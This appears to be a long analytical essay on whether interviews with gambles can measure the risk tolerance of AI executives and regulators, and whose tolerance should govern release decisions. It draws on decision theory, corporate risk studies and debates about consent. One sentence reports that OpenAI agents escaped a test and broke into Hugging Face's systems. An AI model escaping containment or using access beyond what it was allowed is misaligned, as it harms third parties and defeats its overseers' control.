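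A lexicographic executive might still release. If rivals create a background risk, the executive must choose whichever option has the lower total chance of extinction. In the release rule from earlier, delay then has a utility of 1, and the limit on *r* becomes *q*, the background risk. If the company estimates a total risk of 4.9% after release and 5% after delay, the executive must release however small the benefits, and if the estimates are reversed, the executive must delay even if release would cure every disease. Nobody can estimate these risks to a tenth of a percentage point, so errors in the estimates would often determine the decision.

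### When the executive can't compare the options

The executive may have *incomplete* preferences, meaning they don't regard a year's delay as better than, worse than or exactly as good as a small risk of extinction. If an interviewer insists on an answer, the executive may choose release one day and delay the next.

Benavoli and colleagues show why this looks like response noise. They model a person with two utilities, which for the executive could be safety and benefits. When forced to choose, the person combines them using a weight that varies from one occasion to the next. The apparent noise is proportional to the gap between the options' difference in safety and their difference in benefits, so it is largest when one option is much safer and the other has much greater benefits.

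Suppose the executive's weight on safety averages one half and typically varies by 0.1, with the remaining weight on benefit. If release gains 2 units of benefit and loses 1 unit of safety, the executive chooses it about 95% of the time. If it gains 11 units and loses 10, the average advantage is the same, but the executive chooses it only about 59% of the time. If release slightly increases both benefit and safety, they always choose it. A model with constant noise would not reproduce this pattern, and judging an executive's answers about catastrophe by their consistency on modest gambles would overstate the reliability of those answers.

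Asking more questions would give a more precise estimate of the average weight, but the executive might not regard that average as their view. A better interview would let them say that they can't compare the options, and the interviewer could then slightly increase the benefits of release. Someone who had found the two options exactly equal should now prefer release, while someone who couldn't compare them probably still can't. The interview might show that the executive accepts risks below 0.01%, refuses risks above 1%, and has no settled preference in between. A release rule based on these preferences would not cover a model with a 0.1% risk, and reporting the midpoint of the range would hide that.

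### How bad can the worst outcome be?

For someone who does accept continuity, tolerance for a tiny risk depends on whether there is a limit to how bad an outcome can be. The table shows three invented risks, the last of which counts people who would never be born. The final column assumes that nothing can be worse than losing 10 billion lives.

| Chance | Lives lost | Expected loss without a limit | Expected loss with a limit |
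|---|---|---|---|
| One in 1,000 | 1 million | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| One in a million | 10 billion | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| One in a billion | 100 trillion | 100,000 | 10 |

If utility is *unbounded*, meaning there is no limit on how good or bad an outcome can be rated, the least likely scenario matters most, and someone could always invent a less likely and even worse one that matters more. If utility is *bounded*, a sufficiently unlikely scenario hardly matters, however terrible it is. Arrow and others required bounded utilities partly to avoid the St Petersburg paradox, in which a coin-tossing game with ever-doubling prizes has an infinite expected value. Chanel and Chichilnisky cite an analysis by Wolfgang Buchholz and Michael Schymura, who found neither choice satisfactory in economic models of catastrophe. Catastrophes dominated the decision unless utility had a lower bound, in which case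 they played no role and people's implied aversion to risk was implausibly low.

A standard gamble measures only outcomes between its two anchors, so if the worst anchor is a million deaths, the answers don't show how much worse the respondent considers extinction. An executive who gives every death equal weight and tolerates a 0.1% risk of a million deaths should tolerate about a one-in-8-million risk of 8 billion deaths. If they also care about future generations, the risk they should tolerate could be far lower, and the interviewer would need to ask about extinction directly.

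Chichilnisky proposes replacing the continuity axiom with one that lets people respond strongly to rare disasters. In a simple version, a person scores each option by taking a weighted average of its expected utility and the utility of its worst possible outcome, however unlikely that outcome is. Suppose the executive puts 99% of the weight on expected utility and 1% on the worst outcome. If a year's delay has a utility of 0.999, the executive refuses to release however small the risk is, because release can score at most 0.99. If the benefits of release are so large that delay has a utility of only 0.9, the executive accepts risks up to about 9%. This fits the people who turned down the pill but would have taken it for more money.

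The same rule gives strange results when rivals add a background risk. If that risk is even one in a trillion, delay has the same worst outcome as release. The extra weight on that outcome then lowers both scores equally, so it no longer affects the choice. The executive who refused every risk would now accept a risk of almost 0.1%, because of a possibility too unlikely to affect the decision in any other way.

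## Do the answers of executives and regulators predict their decisions?

No published study appears to have put gambles to the leaders of AI companies, their safety staff or the officials who regulate them. *How to Choose a Threshold for an Evaluation Metric* (2024) notes that little has been written on how to identify anyone's tolerance for AI risk. It suggests asking people hypothetical questions that trade a model's accuracy against its possible errors, then fitting a utility function to the answers, but it doesn't develop the method. Surveys of AI experts mostly ask what they believe about the risks. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts judged how severe and how likely 24 risks were. The experts put the chance of a catastrophic outcome above 5% for every risk, even if companies and governments took cost-effective precautions, but these estimates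 don't show what chance they would accept.

The evidence therefore has to come from other fields, mainly business, where the stakes were financial. It gives little reason to think that an interview alone would predict a release decision.

### One company's risk policy

The most detailed case is a 1968 study by the decision analyst Carl Spetzler, reprinted in *Readings on the Principles and Applications of Decision Analysis* (Howard and Matheson, 1984). Spetzler tried to build a single utility function for "Gamma Industrial", a pseudonym for a large industrial company that invested about $90 million a year. He interviewed 36 executives, including the president and vice presidents, and asked each about 40 hypothetical investments.

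A typical question described a $3 million investment that would end in a gain of $5 million or a loss of $3 million. Spetzler asked whether the executive would recommend it at a 75% chance of success and, if so, lowered the chance until the executive refused. The investment breaks even on average at 37.5%, so an executive who stopped at 60% was being cautious. To make the odds vivid, Spetzler showed a red and green wheel and asked the executive to imagine that a single dart would decide the outcome. Some people changed their answers considerably after seeing the wheel.

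Executives who had worked together for years disagreed widely. One $50 million investment would either gain $30 million or lose $25 million, so it would break even on average with a 45% chance of success, but at least one executive wanted a 95% chance. The disagreements grew with the sums at stake. Most people could identify the probability at which they were indifferent only to within about 2.5 percentage points, and Spetzler observed that many cannot tell a 2% chance from a 1% chance. That precision was good enough for decisions about factories, but it is much too coarse to measure an AI executive's risk tolerance if that tolerance is one in a thousand.

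About six months later, Spetzler interviewed the seven top executives again with fewer questions and smaller investments. Their answers were fairly consistent with their earlier ones. Middle managers who took the new interview had moved towards the company average, which they had seen in a report on the first round. Spetzler took this as a sign that they would welcome a policy set by senior management. The shift also means their second answers partly reflected what they thought the company wanted.

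All seven top executives gave nearly risk-neutral answers about projects that could gain or lose up to $300,000, but the company's actual decisions on such projects were more cautious. Spetzler thought that managers lower down probably dropped many risky proposals before the top executives saw them, and he warned that a new policy would fail if the company kept penalising managers for taking risks. The top executives may have described their own preferences accurately, but the company's decisions also depended on people who had different preferences and more to lose.

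The seven then met and agreed on risk neutrality for small investments, although only one of them had been risk-neutral in the interviews. For larger investments, they chose a policy far bolder than their average answer. Spetzler cites research finding that discussion often makes groups bolder. The choice was tentative, and the executives declined to announce it to middle managers. Spetzler's paper ends before anyone could see whether the policy changed what the company did.

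Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer decide together. An analyst who interviewed them separately and averaged their answers could get a figure that neither would support after talking to the other.

### Oil executives and their ventures

Oil companies routinely make risky investments, so researchers have studied their managers more than most. Wehrung (1989), in *Risk Taking over Gains and Losses*, asked executives from 29 firms in Houston and Calgary about a $60 million drilling venture and analysed 113 complete sets of answers. For each of six possible futures, the executives named the lowest price at which the firm should sell its share. In answer to a seventh question, they gave an indifference probability.

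The answers of 59 executives (52%) were fully consistent with expected utility theory, and those of about another quarter were consistent if Wehrung allowed for errors of 10%. This is a respectable result, although with only seven answers each, the executives had few chances to contradict themselves. Whenever Wehrung pointed out that an executive's selling price conflicted with an earlier choice, the executive agreed to change one of them.

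The same executives treated gains and losses very differently. In one version, the venture had a 75% chance of losing $60 million and otherwise broke even, for an average loss of $45 million. In this version, 54% of executives were risk-seeking, meaning they would not have paid $45 million to get out, and 9% were risk-averse, meaning they would have paid more. When the venture instead had a 75% chance of gaining $60 million, 24% were risk-seeking and 33% were risk-averse. An executive's caution about gains did not predict their caution about losses. An AI executive's answers about profitable ventures might therefore do little to predict what they would do when a rival is about to take their customers.

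None of this compares answers with real decisions. Michael Walls, in *An Examination of Risk Propensities in an Organizational Context*, came a little closer by using choices like the ones his subjects made at work. He asked 39 employees of BP Exploration what share of each of ten drilling prospects the company should buy, from nothing to 100%, and 36 replied.

Walls assumed that the utility of gaining *x* dollars is −exp(−*x*/*R*), where *R* is a sum of money that is larger for people who are less cautious. One prospect had an even chance of gaining $4.2 million or losing $1.4 million. For this prospect, the share with the highest expected utility is

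*R* × ln(3) / 5.6

with *R* in millions of dollars. Someone who chose a 75% share therefore had an *R* of about $3.8 million. Averaging over the prospects, Walls's results imply an *R* of about $4.4 million for the seven managers and $3.5 million for the 19 junior staff.

*R* is roughly the largest amount for which a person would accept an even chance of winning *R* or losing half of it. The typical manager would therefore have hesitated over an even chance of gaining $4.4 million or losing $2.2 million. BP Exploration was spending about $300 million a year on exploration, so the possible loss was less than 1% of one year's budget. A company that turned down many such ventures would give up a lot of money to avoid losses it could easily absorb.

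An earlier study by Ralph Swalm may explain this. Walls reports that Swalm found managers' utilities were more closely related to the sums they were used to handling as individuals than to their company's finances. The managers also readily admitted taking the risks that suited their own careers. Asking these managers what the company should do would not have predicted what they did.

One remedy is for the company to declare a utility function and expect everyone to use it. Smith (2022), in *Risk Sharing, Fiduciary Duty, and Corporate Risk Attitudes*, calls this the "subscription model", because employees and shareholders accept the stated preferences when they choose to join. Smith reports that Ronald Howard, a founder of decision analysis, typically found in interviews with top executives that *R* was about one-sixth of the company's book value. For a company with a book value of $6 billion,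 *R* would be $1 billion, hundreds of times higher than the figures for BP's staff.

Researchers can also infer risk tolerance from past decisions. In *Risk Propensity and Firm Performance* (1996), Walls and James Dyer calculate an "implied" utility function for each oil firm and find that a firm's attitude to risk affects its performance. *Ex ante risk propensity and firm performances*, a University of Texas dissertation on the same question, bases its utilities on how firms allocated their capital. This method avoids hypothetical questions, but the analyst has to know what odds the firm believed it faced. Oil companies drill many wells and record a chance of success for each, whereas an AI company makes only a few release decisions and often estimates the risk of catastrophe in words rather than numbers.

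Executives may not think in terms of odds. James March and Zur Shapira concluded in *Managerial Perspectives on Risk and Risk Taking* (1987) that managers take risks without weighing the average outcome against its variability. They found that managers paid little attention to probabilities, focused on whether they would hit important targets, and distinguished sharply between taking risks and gambling. Amodei's objection to comparing AI development with rolling dice is a recent example of that distinction. Managers who think this way believe they can change the odds, so their answers to a question with fixed odds may not match how they would act.

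A person may also have no single "attitude to risk". In *Taking Risks* (1986), MacCrimmon and Wehrung studied executives using investment gambles and a "risk in-basket" of business situations. For *Characteristics of Risk Taking Executives* (1990), they used 13 measures of risk-taking on more than 500 top executives and combined the measures into seven. One measure would have been enough if a single trait had explained all the results.

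### Regulators and politicians

Beyer, Fasolo and colleagues (2015), in *Risk attitudes and personality traits predict perceptions of benefits and risks*, tested the common claim that regulators are risk-averse on people who assess new medicines for European governments. The assessors rated how likely they were to do risky things, such as taking a skydiving class or investing a tenth of their income in a new business, and how risky each activity seemed. They then read a shortened file on a real, unnamed drug and rated the drug's benefits and risks from 1 to 7. Of the 75 assessors who started, 59 finished.

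Assessors who saw more danger in everyday activities tended to see more in the drugs they rated, but their willingness to take risks did not predict how risky they thought the drugs were. This suggests that cautious regulators may differ from bold ones more in what they believe about a product than in how much risk they would accept. The evidence is limited because the sample was small and the assessors did not have to approve or reject the drugs.

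Beyer and colleagues also concluded that most assessors were risk-neutral, contrary to their reputation. But they labelled people "averse" or "seeking" only if their scores were at least one standard deviation from the group's own average. In most groups, this method would classify the majority as neutral, even if every member were extremely cautious.

The same paper describes a workshop that is closer to a release decision. During the 2009 swine flu outbreak, officials had to decide whether to approve a vaccine early, with little data on its safety, or wait while people might be dying of the disease. Senior administrators at the European Medicines Agency modelled how many deaths to expect from approving early or late. The model exposed differences in their attitudes to risk and, according to Beyer and colleagues, helped to ease the tension. The official decision took place separately, so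 the workshop shows that regulators can discuss such a choice in numbers, but not that the numbers determined the decision.

Politicians would oversee any AI regulator, and they seem no more consistent than the people who elect them. Lior Sheffer and colleagues, in *Nonrepresentative Representatives* (2018), gave the same kinds of decision tasks to sitting politicians and to citizens in Belgium, Canada and Israel. The politicians were more inclined than the citizens to continue with a failing investment and to keep whatever policy was described as the status quo. The wording of the options also strongly affected the politicians' willingness to take risks.

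### Choosing a site for nuclear waste

In 1986, the US Department of Energy had five possible sites for the country's first permanent store of highly radioactive waste, and had to recommend three for detailed and very expensive study. It also had a set of utilities when it faced this decision.

The department's analysts first listed what mattered: radioactive leaks over the next 100,000 years, deaths among workers and the public, damage to the environment and nearby communities, and cost. Technical experts estimated how each site would perform. Senior managers supplied the values by saying, for example, how much more it would be worth spending to prevent one death. The analysts combined these answers into a utility function, checked how the ranking of the sites changed under other values, and published the results in May 1986.

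| Rank | Site | Rock | Recommended for study? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yucca Mountain, Nevada | Tuff (volcanic ash) | Yes |
| 2 | Richton Dome, Mississippi | Salt | No |
| 3 | Deaf Smith County, Texas | Salt | Yes |
| 4 | Davis Canyon, Utah | Salt | No |
| 5 | Hanford, Washington | Basalt | Yes |

The department picked the first, third and fifth. It defended the choice of Hanford partly by arguing that the three sites should have different kinds of rock, in case one kind proved unsuitable. This is reasonable, because the analysis had scored each site separately, whereas the department was choosing a set of three. But it doesn't explain why the department chose Deaf Smith County over Richton Dome, which ranked higher and is also in salt. Critics suspected political motives. In 1987, Congress cancelled the studies at Hanford and Deaf Smith County, leaving only Yucca Mountain.

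The managers' utilities therefore correctly predicted two of the department's three choices, hardly better than the average of 1.8 for three sites picked at random. The utilities might have predicted more accurately if the analysts had asked about sets of sites and included everything the department cared about. An AI company's utilities could fail in the same way. If an interview covers deaths and medical benefits but leaves out a planned share sale or a promise to a government, the answers may be honest and still fail to predict whether the company releases a model.

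### Why candid answers are hard to get

Experimenters usually encourage honesty by paying people according to one of their choices, picked at random. If someone says they prefer a gamble to a sure $10, they may have to play it. Nobody can do this with a gamble over a million deaths, so an executive loses nothing by giving an answer they don't mean. Even though Spetzler asked only about money, he thought the greatest problem with the method was making hypothetical questions feel like real decisions.

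Executives also have a reason to understate their risk tolerance. If a chief executive told an interviewer that they would accept a one-in-a-hundred chance of a million deaths, the answer could be used in a lawsuit, a congressional hearing or a rival's advertisement. "Zero" is the safest answer, but it is nearly useless for setting a threshold. If a regulator planned to base a limit on the answers, a company that wanted to release would instead have an incentive to overstate its tolerance, because a higher figure would permit more releases.

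In September 2026, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, posted that AI had a more than 10% chance of killing everyone within a decade. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* reports that many people saw the post as either a blunder or marketing. Anthropic was weeks from a stock market listing that could have valued it at $2 trillion. A statement about how much risk the company's leaders would *accept*, rather than how much they believed there was, would probably have caused even more trouble.

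Spetzler promised his subjects confidentiality and reported their answers as anonymous charts. This works with 36 people, but if only two executives make a decision, a chart would do little to hide who gave which answer. An independent interviewer could keep the answers private and tell the company only whether the two executives' tolerances were far apart. The interviewer could also ask close colleagues to predict each executive's answers. If an executive claimed to accept no risk but all of those colleagues predicted otherwise, there would be some reason to doubt the claim.

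People can also answer sincerely in the wrong role. An executive might be asked what risk they would accept for themselves and their family, what the company should accept given its duties to shareholders, or what a public official should accept for everyone. Suppose they think that, for the public, a catastrophe is 999 units worse than a year's delay and a safe release is one unit better. Their tolerance in the public role is then 0.1%. If a safe release would also make them rich, which they value at nine more units, their personal tolerance is about 1%. The personal answer is about ten times as high and may better predict what they do.

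The interviewer therefore has to name the role, and should probably ask about all three. In Cooper and colleagues' survey, people took fewer risks as policymakers than for themselves, which suggests that the answers will differ even without money at stake.

### What continuing to build reveals

Nobody has published such interviews, so people tend to infer AI leaders' risk tolerance from what they say and do. When a journalist asked Dario Amodei in September 2025 for his "p(doom)", the probability that AI destroys humanity, he gave a 25% chance that things would go "really, really badly" and a 75% chance that they would go really well (Axios, *Amodei on AI*). Anthropic kept building more capable models, but that may not mean Amodei would accept a 25% risk of disaster for the benefits of AI.

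That conclusion follows only if the risk would disappear when Anthropic stopped. Amodei's figure was for the future of AI as a whole, including what other developers do. Under the earlier release rule with background risk, a person's tolerance must be at least (*r* − *q*)/(1 − *q*) to explain continuing, where *r* is the total risk if the company continues and *q* is the risk if it stops. The table shows how quickly this minimum falls as the person expects more risk from other developers.

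| Total risk if the company continues | Total risk if it stops | Lowest tolerance that explains continuing |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0% | 25% |
| 25% | 20% | 6.25% |
| 25% | 24% | 1.3% |
| 25% | 26% | Zero |

In the last row, stopping makes disaster more likely, so even someone who would accept no risk of disaster for any benefit should continue. Amodei's conduct is compatible with every row. His answer is also vague about the harm, since "really, really badly" could mean extinction or something people would recover from.

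Elon Musk, who has put the risk as high as 20%, gave a rare hint about his values after his company released a new model in July 2025. He said that even if AI turned out badly, "I'd at least like to be alive to see it happen". If he meant this literally, he counts watching the outcome as a benefit, which would raise his personal risk tolerance. But the remark was offhand, and it doesn't show how much he would risk to see the outcome or what he would choose on behalf of others.

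The warnings of September 2026 are a good test of how much conduct reveals, because people with similar fears acted differently. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused it and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". Hubinger publicly agreed with Coxon about the danger and said Anthropic did not yet have a plan to keep superintelligent AI under control. But he stayed at the company, which he believed was trying its best. Paul Christiano, who warned that people could permanently lose control of such AI, joined OpenAI's board that same week.

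Their different jobs are at least as likely to reflect a disagreement about whether someone inside a company can make it safer as to show that Coxon is the most cautious of the three. They may also have had different views on taking part in something dangerous, regardless of how much their own participation affects the outcome. The probability that AI ends badly doesn't settle either question. Axios adds that a figure such as 10% can be shorthand inside the labs for enormous uncertainty, so it may not be a firm enough estimate to compare with anyone's risk tolerance.

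Many AI leaders say that they can't safely slow down alone. In an essay quoted in Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed for much longer. OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra days earlier. It had also paused parts of its development the month before, after its agents escaped a test and broke into Hugging Face's systems. The pause is better evidence of caution than the essay because OpenAI had to give something up, but it came after an incident and doesn't show what risk OpenAI would accept before one.

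Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent gave another reason not to pause. He said China wouldn't, and if it pulled ahead in AI, "then nothing else matters". Someone who believes this may think a Chinese lead would be nearly as bad as an AI catastrophe, so they could support rapid development even if AI terrified them. If the sure option in an interview's gamble didn't mention China, their answer would be a poor guide to what they would do.

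Companies' lobbying can also be informative. Alex Bores, a New York legislator, pointed out that technology companies have a long history of saying one thing and paying lobbyists to do the opposite. He cited OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat state proposals for compulsory outside audits. When a rule binds every developer in a state, a company can less easily argue that rivals would carry on regardless, so its opposition is harder to explain by background risk. The company might still object for other reasons, such as thinking the audits would be badly designed.

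The problem of rivals affects safety spending less than most other conduct. Suppose a company rejects a $100 million safeguard that it believes would lower the total chance of a million deaths by one in 10,000. It is then acting as if that catastrophe would cost less than $1 trillion. At Jones's figure of $10 million per life, the cost would be $10 trillion. This comparison holds whatever other developers do, as long as the company really believes the safeguard would reduce the total risk by that much.

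According to an Axios report summarised by Parekh (2026) in *AI*, by November 2026 many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI no longer thought their most capable internal models could be released safely, and some feared that executives would put profit first. Others wanted to stop training new models. OpenAI replied that it had adopted safety requirements that could slow releases. Anthropic said that it might hold back even if doing so hurt the company, and that keeping a model internal doesn't by itself make it safe.

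Even if answers to gambles did not predict decisions, they would help explain why executives and worried employees disagree. Both groups could answer the same questions, with the same stated risks from releasing a model and from what rivals would do. If their answers were similar, the two groups would mainly disagree about how dangerous the models are, and better tests might narrow that disagreement. If the executives accepted ten times as much risk, no test result would resolve the dispute.

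To find out whether the answers also predict decisions, an independent analyst would have to record each executive's tolerance and the company's risk estimates before every release decision, then compare them with what the company decided. This could take years. If a company releases nine out of ten of the models it considers, someone who always predicts "release" has a 35% chance of being right ten times in a row. The analyst would therefore learn most from the delays, and there may be only one or two of them.

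## Whose risk tolerance should count in a release decision?

Suppose an interviewer has measured a chief executive's risk tolerance perfectly. The executive would accept a 2% chance of a million deaths to have a new model's benefits a year sooner, gives the same answer every time and would act on it. The measurement is excellent evidence of what the executive values, but it doesn't give the executive a right to impose that risk on other people. Similarly, a motorcyclist who rides without a helmet may know exactly how much danger they are willing to accept, but that doesn't entitle them to take away their passenger's helmet.

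Expected utility theory can't establish an executive's right to set the acceptable risk for other people, because its axioms concern only whether one person's preferences are consistent. Basing a release decision on the executive's measured risk tolerance requires a separate argument that the executive's preferences should count for more than other people's.

### Asking the passengers

In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2025) compares an AI release to a taxi ride. A taxi carrying a family is approaching a bridge that has started to lift. Jumping the gap would save five minutes, but there is a 1% chance of a crash that kills everyone in the car. The driver asks the family whether to try it, and they say no.

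Häggström compares this driver with Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, who was about to release GPT-5, and thinks three differences each give Altman more reason for restraint. The passengers know the odds of a crash, but nobody has a reliable estimate of the odds of an AI catastrophe. Far more is at stake with AI, both in benefits and in possible deaths. The driver also asked permission, while Altman had asked few or none of the eight billion people he might be endangering.

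The difference in stakes doesn't clearly support that conclusion. Each passenger would be risking their life to gain five minutes, but if AI went well, each person might gain years of healthy life. For an individual, that could be a much better offer at the same odds. It is worse only if extinction is worse than eight billion separate deaths, for instance because it prevents future generations, or if the people in danger are not the ones who would benefit. The lack of permission is a stronger argument, because people are entitled to turn down even a good offer.

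However, getting everyone's permission is impossible. Häggström discusses a 2006 paper by the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson on whether informed consent, which lets a patient refuse an operation, can apply to large engineering projects. If everyone affected could refuse, a single person could stop any dam or airport. But Hansson thinks it is wrong to use the term "informed consent" for an arrangement that "leaves individuals without the right to opt out".

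Hansson has elsewhere proposed that, even without everyone's permission, exposing a person to a risk is acceptable if the exposure is part of a fair social system of risk-taking that works to that person's advantage. Road traffic can pass this test, since drivers endanger one another but all benefit from being allowed to drive. An AI release would fail it if shareholders received most of the gains while everyone shared the danger, even if the total gains were enormous.

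Häggström wants collective consent instead, through elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters understand it. Those voters would have to consider the whole series of releases, because the risks accumulate.

The first nuclear test is a precedent for exposing the public to a risk without asking them. Physicists on the Manhattan Project considered whether the explosion might ignite the atmosphere and end life on Earth. They thought this very unlikely, and the test took place in July 1945. A 1946 report on their calculations still called further work on the question "highly desirable".

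### Delay also affects people who were not asked

Suppose delaying release by a year would postpone medicines that could have saved 100,000 people, while releasing now has a 2% chance of killing a million, or 20,000 expected deaths. On average, more people die if the company waits, and it has asked neither the patients nor the people endangered by release for permission. If anyone could veto a choice that endangers them, the patients would veto delay, other people would veto release, and the company would have no permitted option. A consent rule therefore needs a default for such cases, and the choice of default may determine whether the company releases.

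Many people think that causing deaths is worse than failing to prevent them, which is a reason to make delay the default. But it is hard to believe that this difference justifies delay no matter how many patients an earlier release would save.

Scott Aaronson defended his 2% tolerance partly by arguing that humanity faces other dangers even without advanced AI, and that AI might save us from them. This is a reasonable argument for building AI eventually, but a weak one against a short delay. If those other dangers have a 0.1% chance of ending humanity each year, and AI would remove them completely, waiting a year adds 0.1 percentage points to the risk of extinction. Avoiding that delay would justify a release risk of about 0.1%, one-twentieth of Aaronson's figure.

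A more practical defence of measuring executives' utilities is that somebody has to decide, and company leaders now do so without saying how much risk they accept. A number would be easier to scrutinise than a word like "low". If they published a tolerance of 2%, journalists could ask why it wasn't 0.1%, economists could compare it with the company's spending on safeguards, and legislators could overrule it.

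A limit also works better if the company sets it early. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues write in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) that risk management normally starts by choosing the criteria for acceptable risk, before anyone analyses the risk. Koessler and colleagues add that a threshold can prevent motivated reasoning about what is acceptable. Without one, an executive who has already promised customers a launch date might accept a 3% risk that they would have rejected earlier.

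The danger is that people start to treat a published number as if it had authority. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) argues that AI companies and safety organisations have already taken over decisions about acceptable harm that need democratic deliberation. The paper calls existential risks from AI "speculative", while Häggström considers them urgent. People can evidently disagree about how dangerous AI is and still agree that its developers shouldn't decide how much danger is acceptable.

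### Executives with unusual values

In *Suicidal Compassion* (AI Frontiers, 2026), Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, gives a more specific reason to distrust insiders' preferences. He argues that many influential people at AI companies lean towards total utilitarianism, the view that the best outcome has the greatest sum of wellbeing, whoever experiences it. If AIs could be much happier and more numerous than humans, this view might favour giving them almost everything. Hendrycks cites a paper by Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom describing a compromise in which such AIs would receive 99.99% of resources and humans 0.01%.

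Hendrycks worries that these insiders may have to choose between guaranteeing human survival and keeping open the possibility of vast numbers of happy AIs, and that some would gamble on the AIs. He accepts that possibly none of them want humans to die out.

The release rule shows how much this could matter. Let *e* be a person's utility for human extinction with happy AIs left behind, on a scale where extinction with nothing left behind is 0 and the benefits of release are 1. If the first kind of extinction is the one that release risks, the person should release when

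*r* < (1 − *w*) / (1 − *e*)

where *w* is the utility of delay, as before. With *w* at 0.98, someone who sees no value in the AIs' survival has *e* = 0 and a limit of 2%. If *e* is 0.9, the limit is 20%. If *e* is above 0.98, they would release at any risk. An interviewer who asks about extinction therefore has to say what would come after it.

Hendrycks has little evidence about how common such values are among the people who approve releases. He cites a guess by the researcher Andrew Critch that about 10% of AI professionals are comfortable with human extinction because they think AI would be morally superior, and another 5% because they think AI would be fitter to survive. He also points to company leaders' links with effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. Neither shows what a particular executive would choose, but an interviewer could ask the executive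 directly.

In the Effective Altruism Forum thread *Utilitarianism / Extinction / EA's*, one commenter replied that the movement seems almost obsessively concerned about human extinction, and that a utilitarian can favour human survival because AIs might feel nothing, suffer or fail to build a good future. Another argued that a misaligned AI wouldn't maximise anyone's wellbeing, so even people who want AIs to replace us should want to solve alignment first. A third disagreed, saying that an AI might wipe out humans while looking after its own wellbeing very effectively.

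Utilitarians may also be unusually cautious. Häggström cites Bostrom's estimate that 10¹⁶ people could live on Earth in the future. A one-in-a-million chance of extinction would then mean an average loss of ten billion lives. A utilitarian executive's risk tolerance could be far below or far above the public's, depending largely on whether they think happy AIs could make up for the missing humans.

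Hendrycks prefers *eigenism*, a theory on which people should care more about those they are more closely connected to. A commenter objected that a table in the eigenism paper gives the family dog about 75% of the moral weight of all strangers from different cultures combined. Even if such weights are acceptable in private life, using them to decide on a release would be alarming, because most of the possible victims are strangers to the executive.

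Hendrycks's democratic objection is stronger, because it holds even if utilitarianism is true. He calls it "profoundly undemocratic" to let a worldview that most of the public rejects guide AI, and suggests that the government could eventually block utilitarians' influence inside companies. But screening employees for their moral beliefs would be intrusive and easy to evade. A public limit on risk would constrain executives whatever they believe.

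### Averages and vetoes

If other people's preferences should count too, someone has to combine them. Suppose a release has a 2% risk of catastrophe, so its expected utility is 0.98 for each of these three people.

| Person | Utility of a year's delay | Risk tolerance |
|---|---|---|
| Chief executive | 0.96 | 4% |
| Patient hoping for a new medicine | 0.97 | 3% |
| Teacher | 0.999 | 0.1% |

The average utility of delay is 0.976, which is below the 0.98 for release, so release is better on average. But the teacher prefers delay, so if each person has a veto, the company can't release. The highest risk the group would accept is about 2.4% with averaging and 0.1% with vetoes.

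The economist John Harsanyi proved a theorem in 1955 that supports averaging. Suppose that each person's preferences satisfy von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms, that the group's preferences do too, and that the group is indifferent between two gambles whenever every member is. Then the group's utility must be a weighted sum of the members' utilities. A group that decides by veto has to give up one of these conditions. For example, it may be unable to rank two plans that different members would block, which violates the axiom of completeness.

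The theorem doesn't determine the weights. In the average above, the difference in value between catastrophe and benefits was the same for all three people. We could instead assume that getting the benefits a year sooner is worth the same to each of them, and call that one unit. The catastrophe is then 24 units worse than delay for the executive, 32 for the patient and 999 for the teacher.

| Step that has equal value for everyone | Highest risk the group would accept |
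|---|---|
| From catastrophe to benefits | 2.4% |
| From delay to benefits | 0.28% |

The three people's answers fit both rows equally well. The second assumption seems odd here because the executive might make a fortune from the release, while the teacher might barely notice it. But we can only judge that by knowing about their lives, and gambles can't replace that knowledge. Under the second assumption, adding one person with a tolerance of zero would also reduce the group's limit to zero, giving that person a veto.

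Harsanyi's sum doesn't account for who bears the risk. A release that endangers one city can have the same total as one that spreads the same expected deaths across the world, but many people would find the first less fair. Regulators sometimes consider who is exposed. Koessler and colleagues mention that American oil and gas facilities must meet stricter risk limits for places such as schools, hospitals and prisons.

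A veto avoids having to compare scales and protects people like the teacher, but it lets the most cautious person decide for everyone. About half of the French researchers described earlier refused a one-in-a-billion risk of death for a large sum of money, so even a small group would probably include someone who accepts no risk. A majority vote would be less extreme. It would allow the release in this example, because two of the three people tolerate more than 2%, but it would ignore how strongly the teacher objects.

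### Looking for an option that everyone accepts

Vetoes need not end in deadlock if the company has several options. In *Learning Unanimously Acceptable Lotteries via Queries*, Choo, Goldberg and Teh (2026) study how to find a gamble that every stakeholder accepts, with the options as its possible outcomes. Each stakeholder requires a minimum expected utility and answers only yes or no to each proposed gamble. In their example, each option on its own is unacceptable to at least one stakeholder, but everyone accepts a gamble with a 25% chance of A, a 60% chance of B and a 15% chance of C.

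| Stakeholder | Utility of A | Utility of B | Utility of C | Minimum | Expected utility of the gamble |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.64 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.725 |
| 3 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1 | 0.3 | 0.32 |

This doesn't require comparing people's scales, because each person's utility is compared only with their own minimum.

It wouldn't persuade the teacher, though. If the only options are release and delay, and the teacher's minimum is the utility of delay, any gamble that includes release falls below that minimum. The company would have to add an option the teacher likes better than delay, such as a safer version of the model.

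Choo and colleagues suggest that a company could mix options in practice by sending 90% of requests to a powerful model and 10% to a safer one. This makes sense for everyday errors, which average out over many requests. It may do little to prevent a catastrophe, since one terrorist who reaches the powerful model could be enough to cause one.

A stakeholder first accepts or rejects each option separately. The next questions mix an accepted option with a rejected one, and each answer halves the range of possible odds at which the stakeholder would switch between accepting and rejecting the mix. With three options and utilities in steps of 0.01, this takes up to about 31 questions per person. Steps of one in a million are 10,000 times finer but would take about 83 questions, less than three times as many.

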